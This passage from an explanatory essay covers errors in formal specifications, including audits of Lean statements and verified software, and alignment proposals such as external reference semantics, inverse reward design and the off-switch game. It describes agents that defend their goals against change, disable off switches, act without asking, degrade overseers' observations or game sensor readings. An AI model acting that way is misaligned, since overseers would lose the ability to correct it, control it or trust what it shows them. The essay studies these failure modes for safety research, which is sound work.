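| Copying a source that misreports the problem | 15 | Writing "equal to" where the original has "at most" |
| Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | Putting a bracket in the wrong place |
| Copying a mathematical mistake in the source | 1 | Erdős's problem 728 |

The maintainers also audited a random sample of 100 statements that were not open problems and found at least 14 unfaithful ones. That rate is well above the roughly 4% implied by 291 out of 7,559, so the collection probably contains many unnoticed errors. Seven of the 14 errors were mild, because the statements were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Four statements were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended.

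Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead used programs to search five popular benchmarks and their variants for faults. The programs gave 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. These totals count some problems several times, so they aren't error rates. But in the largest benchmark, FormalMath, the programs certified 141 faults among 5,560 statements. They could certify only faults that make a statement unprovable or empty.

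Simple subject matter seems to help. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which an AI system had translated into Lean. An earlier system had resolved 44 of them, and a human reviewer found no misstatements among those. This is encouraging because misstated conjectures are usually easier to resolve than correct ones, so errors should be overrepresented among the 44. With so few cases, though, an error rate of up to about 7% among resolved conjectures is still plausible. Adamczewski expects some of the 492 to be misstated. When newer models resolved 147 of them, a second checker rejected the solutions to five because of an unusual defect in the Lean translations.

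The proportion of faulty statements ranges from perhaps a few percent to more than half, depending on how complicated the mathematics is and how strictly the auditors compare the formal and informal versions.

### What AI proofs exposed

In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved another Erdős problem, number 124, from a statement in *Formal Conjectures*. In Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean users' forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the statement before people got excited. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, replied that Erdős had posed two versions and the AI had solved the easier one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the formal statement a misformalisation. Bloom says the proof answers a question Erdős asked in print, though Erdős may have meant the harder version and miswritten it. Skill with Lean cannot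 settle this disagreement, because it is about V.

A formal proof can also depend on more than its description suggests. In May 2026 a company told Buzzard that it had formalised an entire AI-generated paper refuting a conjecture of Erdős. According to *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a July 2026 post on Buzzard's Xena Project blog, the Lean code proved that the refutation follows if a deep theorem of number theory is true. The code and the theorem were both correct, but the description left out the assumption. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's work on the Yang–Mills problem in physics, arguing that the released Lean code proves a weak kind of existence that the official problem explicitly excludes.

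OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, avoided this kind of dispute over its main statement because OpenAI took the Lean version almost unchanged from *Formal Conjectures*. People with no stake in this particular proof had already written and reviewed it. But when Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the accompanying paper with the Lean code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, they found that the two prove some intermediate results differently. For one estimate, the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the code uses five, which gives a weaker result. The theorem still holds, and OpenAI told Hindustan Times (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*) that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

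Bastounis and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small example. They gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it instead wrote a valid proof with the correct factors. Similarly, a designer who writes an argument for why a goal is safe and asks an AI to formalise it may get code that compiles but no longer matches the argument.

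### Verified software

Engineers who prove programs correct have the same difficulty, and their programs must also run on real machines. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three systems that came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code connecting the proved part to the network and the disk, about which the proofs made false assumptions. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

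The second well-known case from 2017 concerns WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Researchers had proved that its "handshake" keeps the encryption key secret and lets the device and the network confirm each other's identity. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protocol without contradicting either result. They replayed a handshake message, which made a device install the same key a second time. This reset a counter meant to ensure that every packet was encrypted differently, and once the counter values repeated, an attacker could decrypt traffic. The proof did not cover when a device should install a key, so the specification included only part of what was needed to keep users' traffic private.

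### How to check a statement

A formaliser can start by checking a definition against test cases. Suppose a definition of "all coefficients are odd" for polynomials requires the i-th coefficient to be odd for every whole number i. The polynomial x + 1 should qualify. But Lean treats every coefficient above the highest power as zero, which is even, so x + 1 fails the test, and so does every other polynomial. Any theorem about polynomials satisfying this definition would be vacuously true, because there are none. *Formal Conjectures* had this error, and its maintainers fixed it by limiting i to at most the polynomial's degree.

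The next step is to prove general facts that should follow from the definition. In another case, the collection defined a group as having "polynomial growth" if the number of elements reachable in n steps is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The whole numbers under addition should have this property, since n steps of size 1 reach 2n + 1 of them. But the definition included n = 0, where one element is reachable and C·0ᵈ is zero for any positive d, so the bound fails. Setting d to zero makes the bound a constant, which 2n + 1 eventually exceeds. Trying to prove that the whole numbers have polynomial growth would have exposed the error. Tests and supporting lemmas now make up 36.4% of the collection, which gives some idea of the work involved.

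Two people can also formalise the same idea separately and try to prove their versions equivalent. If the proof fails, at least one version is wrong or the idea was ambiguous. This catches individual slips well but is worse at catching mistakes they both make. In the table above, 39 of the 291 errors (13%) came from something the source left unstated or got wrong, and two people formalising the same text could easily both make them. Proving equivalence can also take real work. Mathematicians move freely between two definitions of a "perfect set" on paper, but in Lean somebody has to prove that they agree.

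Someone can check a formal statement by translating it back into ordinary language, preferably without having seen the original, and comparing the translation with the original. Researchers have automated this with language models, but the results depend heavily on who does the comparing. For one translation program, Ospanov and colleagues found that an automated judge approved about 97% of the outputs, while human experts approved about 66%. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models to look for specific kinds of error, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. A reviewer that raises too many alarms is still more useful than one that approves too much, because a person can dismiss false alarms but has no reason to look at a statement that has passed.

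Finally, the checkers can look for degenerate solutions by using a theorem prover to try to prove the statement, disprove it, and derive a contradiction from its assumptions. One problem in the CombiBench benchmark involved the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The formaliser wrote that N is a period and that no smaller natural number is one. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every sequence. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a prover can derive any conclusion from a contradiction. *Formal Conjectures* runs provers across its whole collection for this purpose, and most of what they find are misstatements.

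This search finds errors that make a statement very easy to prove or disprove. It would probably have missed at least the seven statements in the 100-statement audit that had changed meaning but were no easier than before. Such errors are the least harmful kind in mathematics but may not be in a goal, because an agent can optimise a slightly wrong U for a long time without anything looking absurd.

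### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to make formal specifications the basis of AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. They acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models of the physical world accurate enough to support strong guarantees about it.

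The main plan for getting the specification right is to have people write it with AI help, in a language that experts can audit. Safeguarded AI, a British government programme that Dalrymple has led, follows this approach for particular applications, such as running an electricity grid. It has also funded research on how groups could deliberate about what a specification should require. The 2025 and 2026 audits of Lean statements, which tested AI help with a similar task, suggest that AI is already valuable for finding contradictions and loopholes, but less reliable as the final judge of whether a formal text means what its authors intended.

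Limiting the specification to safety makes the task easier because the specification only has to exclude everything unacceptable, whereas a full goal has to rank outcomes correctly, so errors in either direction matter. If a safety specification also excludes some harmless plans, the system becomes less useful but no more dangerous, so the people writing it can be deliberately strict when they are unsure. Strictness doesn't help if they describe the wrong quantity. For example, if the rule is that every sensor on the grid must read within its limits, an agent can satisfy it by smoothing the readings. A verifier will approve that plan unless the rule refers to the state of the grid itself and the world model includes tampering with sensors.

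### Why a goal about the world is harder to check

Testing a definition of polynomial growth is easy because we can write down the whole numbers exactly and already know the answer. To test a goal about the world, the designer must describe a scenario in the terms that U takes as input, which might be a complete physical history, and must also know how good the scenario is according to V. Only very simple scenarios can be described in those terms. People can judge many familiar situations, but a strong optimiser will look for unfamiliar ones.

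Mathematicians also start with a large shared library of definitions that thousands of later proofs have tested, but there is no comparable library for "person", "consent" or "harm". Even the mathematical library has gaps. In November 2025 Buzzard pointed out on Lean Zulip that it still lacked two of the definitions needed to state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous problem in number theory.

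The chance of an error also grows with the number of definitions. Suppose a goal relies on 20 definitions, and each has a 14% chance of being unfaithful, the rate found in the audit of *Formal Conjectures*. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. If checking cut the error rate to 2%, that chance would rise to about 67%, which still leaves about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistake. Most such mistakes might be harmless, but the designer wouldn't know which.

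Missing an error also has different consequences for a goal than for a theorem statement. When a prover exploits a bad statement, someone reads the suspiciously short proof, corrects the statement and tries again. Designers of a goal can do something similar by having a planner produce its best plan and reading it before anything acts on it. This is probably their most useful check, because it examines the region where U is highest. But it requires a planner that produces plans honestly, a world model that predicts their effects, and a reader who can recognise a bad plan even when it is long and unfamiliar. A planner weaker than the eventual agent may also miss a loophole that the agent would find.

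Some parts of a specification can therefore be checked more thoroughly than others. If a part predicts what a person will do in the next hour, the designer can compare its predictions with what the person does and keep correcting it. There is no list of correct answers against which to check a procedure for extracting a person's values from their behaviour. The same is true of a goal defined by what people would conclude after very long reflection, because a designer can test the account of how they reason today but cannot observe where the reasoning would end.

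## Treating the written goal as evidence of the intended one

Checking will miss some mistakes, so a designer may want an agent that expects its written goal to contain them. The agent treats U as its authors' attempt to express V, rather than as the definition of what is good, and works out what V probably is, given that they wrote U. Yudkowsky proposed such a design in 2001, and later researchers have turned parts of the idea into mathematics and working programs.

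### Why an agent defends its goals

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined an agent with three final goals whose programmers want to delete the third. If the agent blocks the change, its future self will work towards all three goals, but if it allows the change, only two. The agent judges both futures by its current goals, so it blocks the change. It would reach this conclusion even without a survival instinct, as long as it was certain that its current goals were correct.

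The same agent has no reason to defend its subgoals against change, because it pursues them only as means to its goal. If it carries an umbrella because it expects rain, it will put the umbrella down when the forecast changes. Even before then, it has a reason to keep listening to forecasts, because they mostly change when the umbrella has become useless.

Yudkowsky wanted final goals to behave the same way, and called the design "external reference semantics". The agent's goal refers to something outside the agent, and the agent treats its current description of that thing as a hypothesis with a probability attached. The programmers know more about that thing than the agent does, so their request to delete the third goal is evidence that the goal was never part of V. That evidence is useful to an agent trying to achieve V.

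An agent that tries to achieve "whatever my goal file contains" can succeed by editing the file. An agent that tries to achieve a fixed list of things won't do this, but it will defend the list even if it contains a mistake. An agent that tries to achieve "the thing this list approximately describes" has no motive to edit the file or to defend a mistake in the list.

In Yudkowsky's example of how this uncertainty affects decisions, a plan has a 90% chance of satisfying the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, so the plan has an 81% chance of achieving what the programmers meant. For most choices, the chance that the description is right applies equally to every plan and doesn't affect the decision. It does matter if one of the plans would cut the agent off from its programmers, because the agent would then lose its chance to find out what is wrong with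 the description.

### What approval is worth

Yudkowsky uses 100,000 possible worlds to work through a case in which the agent is 90% sure that some action is good, and the programmers may approve, disapprove, or say nothing.

| | Approve | Disapprove | Say nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action is good | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| Action is bad | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Resulting probability that it is good | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% | |

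Approval raises the agent's probability that the action is good from 90% to 99.86%, and disapproval lowers it to 0.10%. Silence raises it slightly, because these programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions than good ones.

Approval is strong evidence here because the programmers approve only 1% of bad actions. If they approved 10%, the chance that an approved action was bad would rise from 0.14% to about 1.4%. For the same reason, an agent that understands where approval comes from gains nothing by forcing it. If it rewired its programmers to approve of everything, they would approve good and bad actions equally often, so their approval would leave the probability that an action was good at 90%.

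A badly built version loses this protection. Yudkowsky warns that unless the uncertainty is defined very carefully, the supposed goals will probably become proxies for whatever signals adjust them. Suppose the code simply gives an action more weight whenever someone presses an "approve" button, and the agent wants a future that scores highly by the weights it will have then. The agent's real goal is to get the button pressed. The code may label the weight a probability, but as Yudkowsky writes, "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." A real probability has to be about something that pressing the button doesn't change.

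The agent's trust in its programmers is also limited. A young agent believes its programmers are reliable mainly because they say so, and unreliable programmers would say the same. If it later reads about human nature and concludes there is at least a 0.2% chance that self-serving biases have distorted everything they taught it, nothing they say can raise its confidence in them above 99.8%. Yudkowsky regards this limit as unavoidable and warns programmers against exaggerating to get round it. If they state 100 claims with 99% confidence and only 95 turn out to be true, the agent will learn to read their "99%" as 95%.

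The programmers can pass on judgements they cannot fully explain. If they call an action a bad idea but aren't sure why, the agent should infer that there may be a good reason nobody has identified. The warning is then still some evidence against the action, even if any argument they gave for it turns out to be wrong.

An AI that accepts correction can still do harm if the correction comes too late. In one of Yudkowsky's invented dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. It readily accepts that this was a misunderstanding, but by then it has already converted the American Midwest. In the next dialogue, the AI weighs a few seconds' delay against the damage it would do if it were wrong, and asks first.

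### Mistakes in the design itself

External reference semantics lets an agent correct its description of the goal, but the code that makes the corrections may also be faulty. Yudkowsky proposes "causal validity semantics" to handle such faults. The agent treats all its code as the result of a causal chain that began with its programmers' intentions, and looks for places where something else interfered. Similarly, a person who types "frqendly" instead of "friendly" corrects the typo without first needing proof that "frqendly" is a worse word. Programming slips, bits flipped by radiation and a misconceived architecture all count as interference, and the agent should rewrite itself as its programmers ought to have written it. Ideally, it should also replace causal validity semantics itself if its programmers come to regret using it.

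Treating the written goal as evidence should catch errors like the flipped sign in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. The rating instructions penalised sexually explicit text, so an agent that reasoned about why its reward was higher for such text would probably have inferred a bug.

The proposal has a gap that Yudkowsky acknowledges. It relies on the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause, but if the agent traces the causes back far enough, it reaches a time before life, when nothing was valid or invalid. Applied consistently, the rule would leave the agent with no valid goals. Yudkowsky replies that this would also remove any reason to follow the rule, and suggests that the agent should use its philosophy as a whole to judge each part. He admits to being "slightly shaky" on this.

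Causal validity semantics is a prose description, with no supporting formula or experiment. Somebody would have to write the code that distinguishes intentions from accidents, and if that code mistook the programmers' real intention for an accident, the agent would "repair" itself in the wrong direction. Yudkowsky concedes that an agent probably needs some correct content to find the rest, much as a learner needs some knowledge to notice mistakes. The design therefore reduces, but doesn't eliminate, what the programmers must get right.

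### Inferring the intended reward

Yudkowsky left open how much an agent should infer about a programmer's intentions from a piece of code. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) gave a formula for this in *Inverse Reward Design*. They observed that designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind and make sure it works in those. The reward is therefore good evidence about how the designer wants the agent to behave in those situations, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

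Let M be the environment the designer had in mind, and V_M(π_U) the intended value of the behaviour that U produces in it. The model assumes that the designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour they value:

$$P(U \mid V, M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,V_M(\pi_U)\big)}{\sum_{U'}\exp\big(\beta\,V_M(\pi_{U'})\big)}$$

The sum runs over all the rewards the designer could have written, and β measures how good they are at choosing among them. Bayes' rule then gives the agent's belief about V after it reads U:

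$$P(V \mid U, M) \;\propto\; P(V)\,P(U \mid V, M)$$

Suppose a designer is programming a robot to cross a garden, where each step lowers a route's value by 1. The dirt path takes six steps and the lawn takes four. If the designer minds footprints on the grass, the lawn's value drops by another 4, so the path is worth −6 and the lawn −8. If the designer doesn't mind, the lawn is worth −4. The designer can write a reward that penalises grass, which sends the robot along the path, or one that ignores grass, which sends it across the lawn. With β = 1, a designer who minds writes the penalty with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, and one who doesn't mind writes it with probability 0.12. If the robot starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely and is given the reward with the penalty, it becomes 88% sure that the designer minds.

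Now suppose the robot meets lava, which the garden did not contain. The reward doesn't mention lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally gives lava a value of zero. But any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour in the garden, so the omission isn't evidence of what the designer thinks of lava. A robot that treats the reward as evidence therefore keeps its prior belief about lava.

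The robot needs a way to plan with that belief. Suppose each step is worth −1, and a short cut across lava takes three steps while the safe route takes six. If lava is equally likely to be worth 0 or −100, the short cut has an expected value of −53 and the robot avoids it. But if lava is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, the two possibilities cancel out and the robot takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximising expected reward is equivalent to using the average of all the candidate rewards, which ignores the uncertainty. They therefore made their robot risk-averse by having it plan for the worst of a sample of candidates, which is one of several ways to act under many possible goals.

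"Inverse Reward Design" tested a robot that treats its written reward as evidence of the intended one and acts cautiously when unsure what was intended. The tests used grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the reward had been designed without it. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. In both versions, it avoided lava much better than a robot that took the reward literally.

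The harder versions had no lava detector. The robot instead observed 50 numbers for each square, and their typical values depended on the terrain. When the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples each of grass, dirt and target, the results were similar to the earlier ones. When the designer first trained a classifier to label every square as one of the three known terrains, both robots did worse. The classifier had to give lava one of those three labels, and on many maps it probably labelled at least one lava square as the target.

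Inverse reward design therefore handles omissions well if they made no difference in the environment the designer had in mind, but it handles slips badly. If the garden's designer does mind the grass but accidentally writes the reward that ignores it, the robot will assign an 88% probability to the designer not minding, and a higher β would raise that probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their model of designers' mistakes is simple and that future versions should allow for systematic errors. They also point out that the cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, and suggest that it should ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that suggestion, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines it with cautious planning.

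A designer can also misjudge what the robot can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, study a person who states part of a goal and gives a plan that they believe would achieve all of it. For example, the owner of a cauldron might ask a robot to fill it, expecting the robot to carry buckets, when it has only a leaky hose. The robot works out how the room would look if the plan went as the owner expects, with the cauldron full and the floor dry. It can't achieve both, so it asks whether the dry floor matters. Asking whether a full cauldron is all the owner wants would be no use, because people leave out things they take for granted. If the owner says the dry floor does matter, the robot reports that it can't do the job.

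In general, the robot keeps asking about such details until it finds a plan that is guaranteed to satisfy the true goal or determines that none exists. In the worst case, it asks about every detail of the expected result. In early tests on standard planning problems, the method reduced the number of questions. But it requires the robot to have an exact model of what the person believes about the robot. It also accounts only for conditions the person left out, so if they state one they don't want, the robot will still try to satisfy it.

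### The off-switch game

The robot in Lavaland learns about V from a single act, the writing of U. In an assistance game, which researchers also call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent can go on learning. A person and an agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. They try to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

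where s is the state of the environment, a^H and a^R are the actions of the person and the agent, and γ is at most 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent can score well only by finding out what θ is, so it has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and respond to corrections.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used a very small game of this kind to study whether an agent would let a person switch it off. The agent is considering one action. It can take the action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off. Suppose the agent thinks the action has a 0.7 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.3 chance of being worth −20, and the person knows which value is correct.

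| Agent's choice | If the action is good (0.7) | If the action is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than the next-best choice, because the person will block the action only when it would do harm. If U_a is the action's value to the person, the paper's first theorem gives the gain as

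$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,P(U_a>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a>0],\;\; P(U_a<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a<0]\,\big\}$$

which here is the smaller of 7 and 6. If the person always judges correctly, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

The agent values the off switch because the person knows something about whether the action is good. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the agent off whether the action was good or bad, waiting to see if it struck would have an expected value of 0.5, and the agent would do better to act at once for an expected value of 1.

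People make mistakes, however. If the person in the example judges correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 7q − 6(1 − q). This is more than 1, the value of acting at once, if the person is right more than about 54% of the time. But if the agent is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7, and the person would have to be right about 98% of the time. An agent that is completely certain will wait only for a person who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person signals their preferences to the agent. In that model, an agent without uncertainty will disable its off switch if the person's rationality is limited.

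Sometimes the agent should act without waiting for an answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The result also assumes that no value is lost by asking. If waiting for an answer lost more than 6 units of value in the example, the agent would act without asking.

A designer might try to strengthen the incentive by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies. The paper finds that this makes the agent less useful, because it becomes worse at choosing which action to propose, and that the loss grows with the number of available actions. Extra uncertainty also doesn't help if the agent can learn about the person in another way, since it might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists three conditions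 for the result: the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated, the person's decisions are sufficiently rational, and the agent has no better way to get the same information. The later problem of "fully updated deference", in which an agent has learned all it expects to learn from people and stops deferring, arises when these conditions fail.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the agent in the game is already trying to maximise the person's utility, and nobody knows how to build such an agent. This seems right. The theorem shows that an agent with that goal doesn't need to know its details, but somebody still has to specify who the person is, what counts as their decision, and how their decisions relate to what they value. Those definitions are also part of the formalisation, and the agent treats them as certain.

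### When the agent knows more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The agent has code that works properly on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

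| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person's best policy is to block the code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. The older code then contributes (3 − 1)/4, and the newer code, which the person allows only on version 2.0, contributes 5/4. An agent that shares the person's goals exactly will therefore sometimes act without asking a perfectly rational person.

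If the agent could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision correctly, for an average payoff of 2, and the agent could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make all the decisions. Short of that, giving the person more information or allowing limited communication can make the best agent defer less often, even though better information or communication never lowers the payoff the two can achieve together.

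Because the model is correct in these games, bypassing the person causes no loss as measured by the intended goal. The worry is that an agent following the best strategy gives up some of the protection that deferring provides against errors the model leaves out. The agent may even have a reason to reduce what the person can see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies actions that leave the person with less informative observations than another available action would, and Garber and colleagues cite it as showing that assistance games can reward such tampering.

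### From two goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

Even with the right goal and no hidden information, an agent can fail to learn what a person is trying to tell it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked and two remain. The person wants a shape that needs either both remaining blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top.

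The robot initially gives the first shape probability b, and assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants the first shape must place a block at the side, but someone who wants the second is equally likely to start at the side or on top. When the person places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the first shape therefore rises only to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

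Suppose b, the robot's initial probability that the person wants the first shape, is 0.2. If the person starts at the side, b rises only to about 0.33, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the second shape. If the person starts on top, the robot puts the last block at the side, which also completes the second shape. When the person wants the first shape but the robot begins more than two-thirds confident in the second, the robot will complete the second wherever the person places their block.

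In the paper's solution, the robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wants the second shape can signal this by starting on top, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. The robot becomes certain after one move, whatever it believed before. For games where every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward, the paper shows how to find such a code quickly and proves that it is optimal. But the person has to use the same code. Someone who wants the second shape but starts at the side without meaning to signal anything will get the wrong shape, because the robot's model of them is wrong.

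Finding the best code is much harder in general. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game that repeats over many rounds, in which the person's preference can change each round and the assistant sees only what the person does. Even ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player give 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. They present the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee, which is that over many rounds the two players average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised programs could solve a large class of problems that seem to require exhaustive search. This limit applies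 to the worst case, so an assistant may do better on ordinary tasks, but the guarantee holds only if the person follows an algorithm too.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger game with real people. An assistant helps someone build a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft, but can't see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain a point for each correctly placed or removed block and lose one for each mistake.

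A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues note that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might then gain by preventing the person from building. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict both the finished house and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search for good moves. During training, a program simulated the person by combining planning with imitation of five people recorded in 18 building sessions.

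With this simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3% and saved the person only four actions. Real participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the remaining extra blocks.

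This is good evidence that an agent can handle uncertainty over a very large number of goals and treat a small correction as information about a larger mistake. But the researchers could calculate the true reward during training because they had an exact plan of every house, and most human goals have no equivalent. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting descriptions of many tasks, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant has completed the task. The judge's standard would then be a written goal, and the assistant would learn to be uncertain about which task the user intended, but not about whether the judge was right.

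## When the agent's picture of its own error is wrong

An agent that treats its written goal as evidence needs a model of how its designers' words and actions relate to what they want, and that model can also be wrong. The designers might tell the agent that its model contains mistakes and rely on it to allow for them. Whether this helps depends on how much the agent knows about the mistakes.

### Knowing only that the goal is wrong

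Stuart Armstrong's essay *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows U differs from V but has no idea how. Write W = V − U for the error. If the agent has no reason to expect the error to go one way rather than the other, it might treat any error W as exactly as likely as its opposite, −W. The errors then cancel on average, so for every policy π

$$\mathbb{E}[V(\pi)] = U(\pi) + \mathbb{E}[W(\pi)] = U(\pi)$$

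The policy with the highest expected V is also the one with the highest U, so the agent behaves as if its goal were right even though it knows the goal is wrong.

The essay's example is a nail factory where V counts nails and U counts straight pieces of metal. One plan makes a million pieces of metal and no nails, so it scores a million on U and zero on V. If the error W = V − U is as likely to be −W as W, the agent must give the goal U − W = 2U − V the same weight as V. That goal counts each piece of metal twice and subtracts the nails, so the plan scores two million on it. The average of zero and two million is one million, which is the plan's score on U. Nobody would want 2U − V, and an agent that knew this would no longer expect its errors to cancel.

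The earlier example of choosing among a million options shows the same effect. If V and the error have the same normal distribution, an agent that allows for the error expects V to be half of U, and halving every score doesn't change which option scores highest. If the agent knows the errors are heavy-tailed, it can recognise a score of 67 as almost certainly a mistake and choose something else.

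### Knowing what kind of error to expect

The essay next tells the agent that maximising U would turn out worse than following some default policy π₀. This means that V(π₀) > V(π_U), which we can rearrange as

$$W(\pi_0) - W(\pi_U) > U(\pi_U) - U(\pi_0)$$

The agent can rule out every error that fails this condition. The remaining errors don't average to zero, so the agent adds their average to U and maximises the sum. The condition is stricter for a more capable agent, because its right-hand side grows as the agent gets better at raising U.

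A commenter on the essay objects that the agent may find another policy that exploits the error differently. Suppose the default is worth 0 under both goals, the best plan scores 10 on U, and a close variant scores 9.9. Each plan's error is equally likely to be +20 or −20. If the agent learns that the best plan is worse than the default, it can infer that this plan's error is −20. If the two errors are independent, the agent switches to the variant, which it still expects to be worth 9.9. If similar plans share the same error, it expects both to be worth about −10 and avoids both.

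The agent therefore needs to know how errors in different plans are related. Armstrong thinks people can supply a lot of this information. They know that they leave out things they value, that many goods have diminishing returns, and that they are overconfident about how complete their instructions are. He also wants the agent to treat each patch to its goal as evidence of other omissions. An ordinary maximiser told not to run over a baby will steer round the baby and crush a vase. Armstrong's robot infers from the same instruction that there are probably other things it shouldn't crush.

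The same robot can learn from its authors' overconfidence. Suppose the short route would crush two unfamiliar objects, the penalty for going round is 5, and the penalty for crushing an important object is 10. Its authors first say that one object in twelve is important, then raise this to one in nine after some accidents, and later to one in six. Even at one in six, the expected penalty for the short route is about 3.3, so the robot takes it. But if the robot notices that its authors keep underestimating the proportion and raises it to one in three, the expected penalty is about 6.7 and it goes round.

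### When the intended goal is not on the list

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong, AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that averaging several slightly wrong goals produces another slightly wrong goal. The average may withstand more optimisation pressure than any single candidate, but he sees no reason to think it could withstand an unlimited amount.

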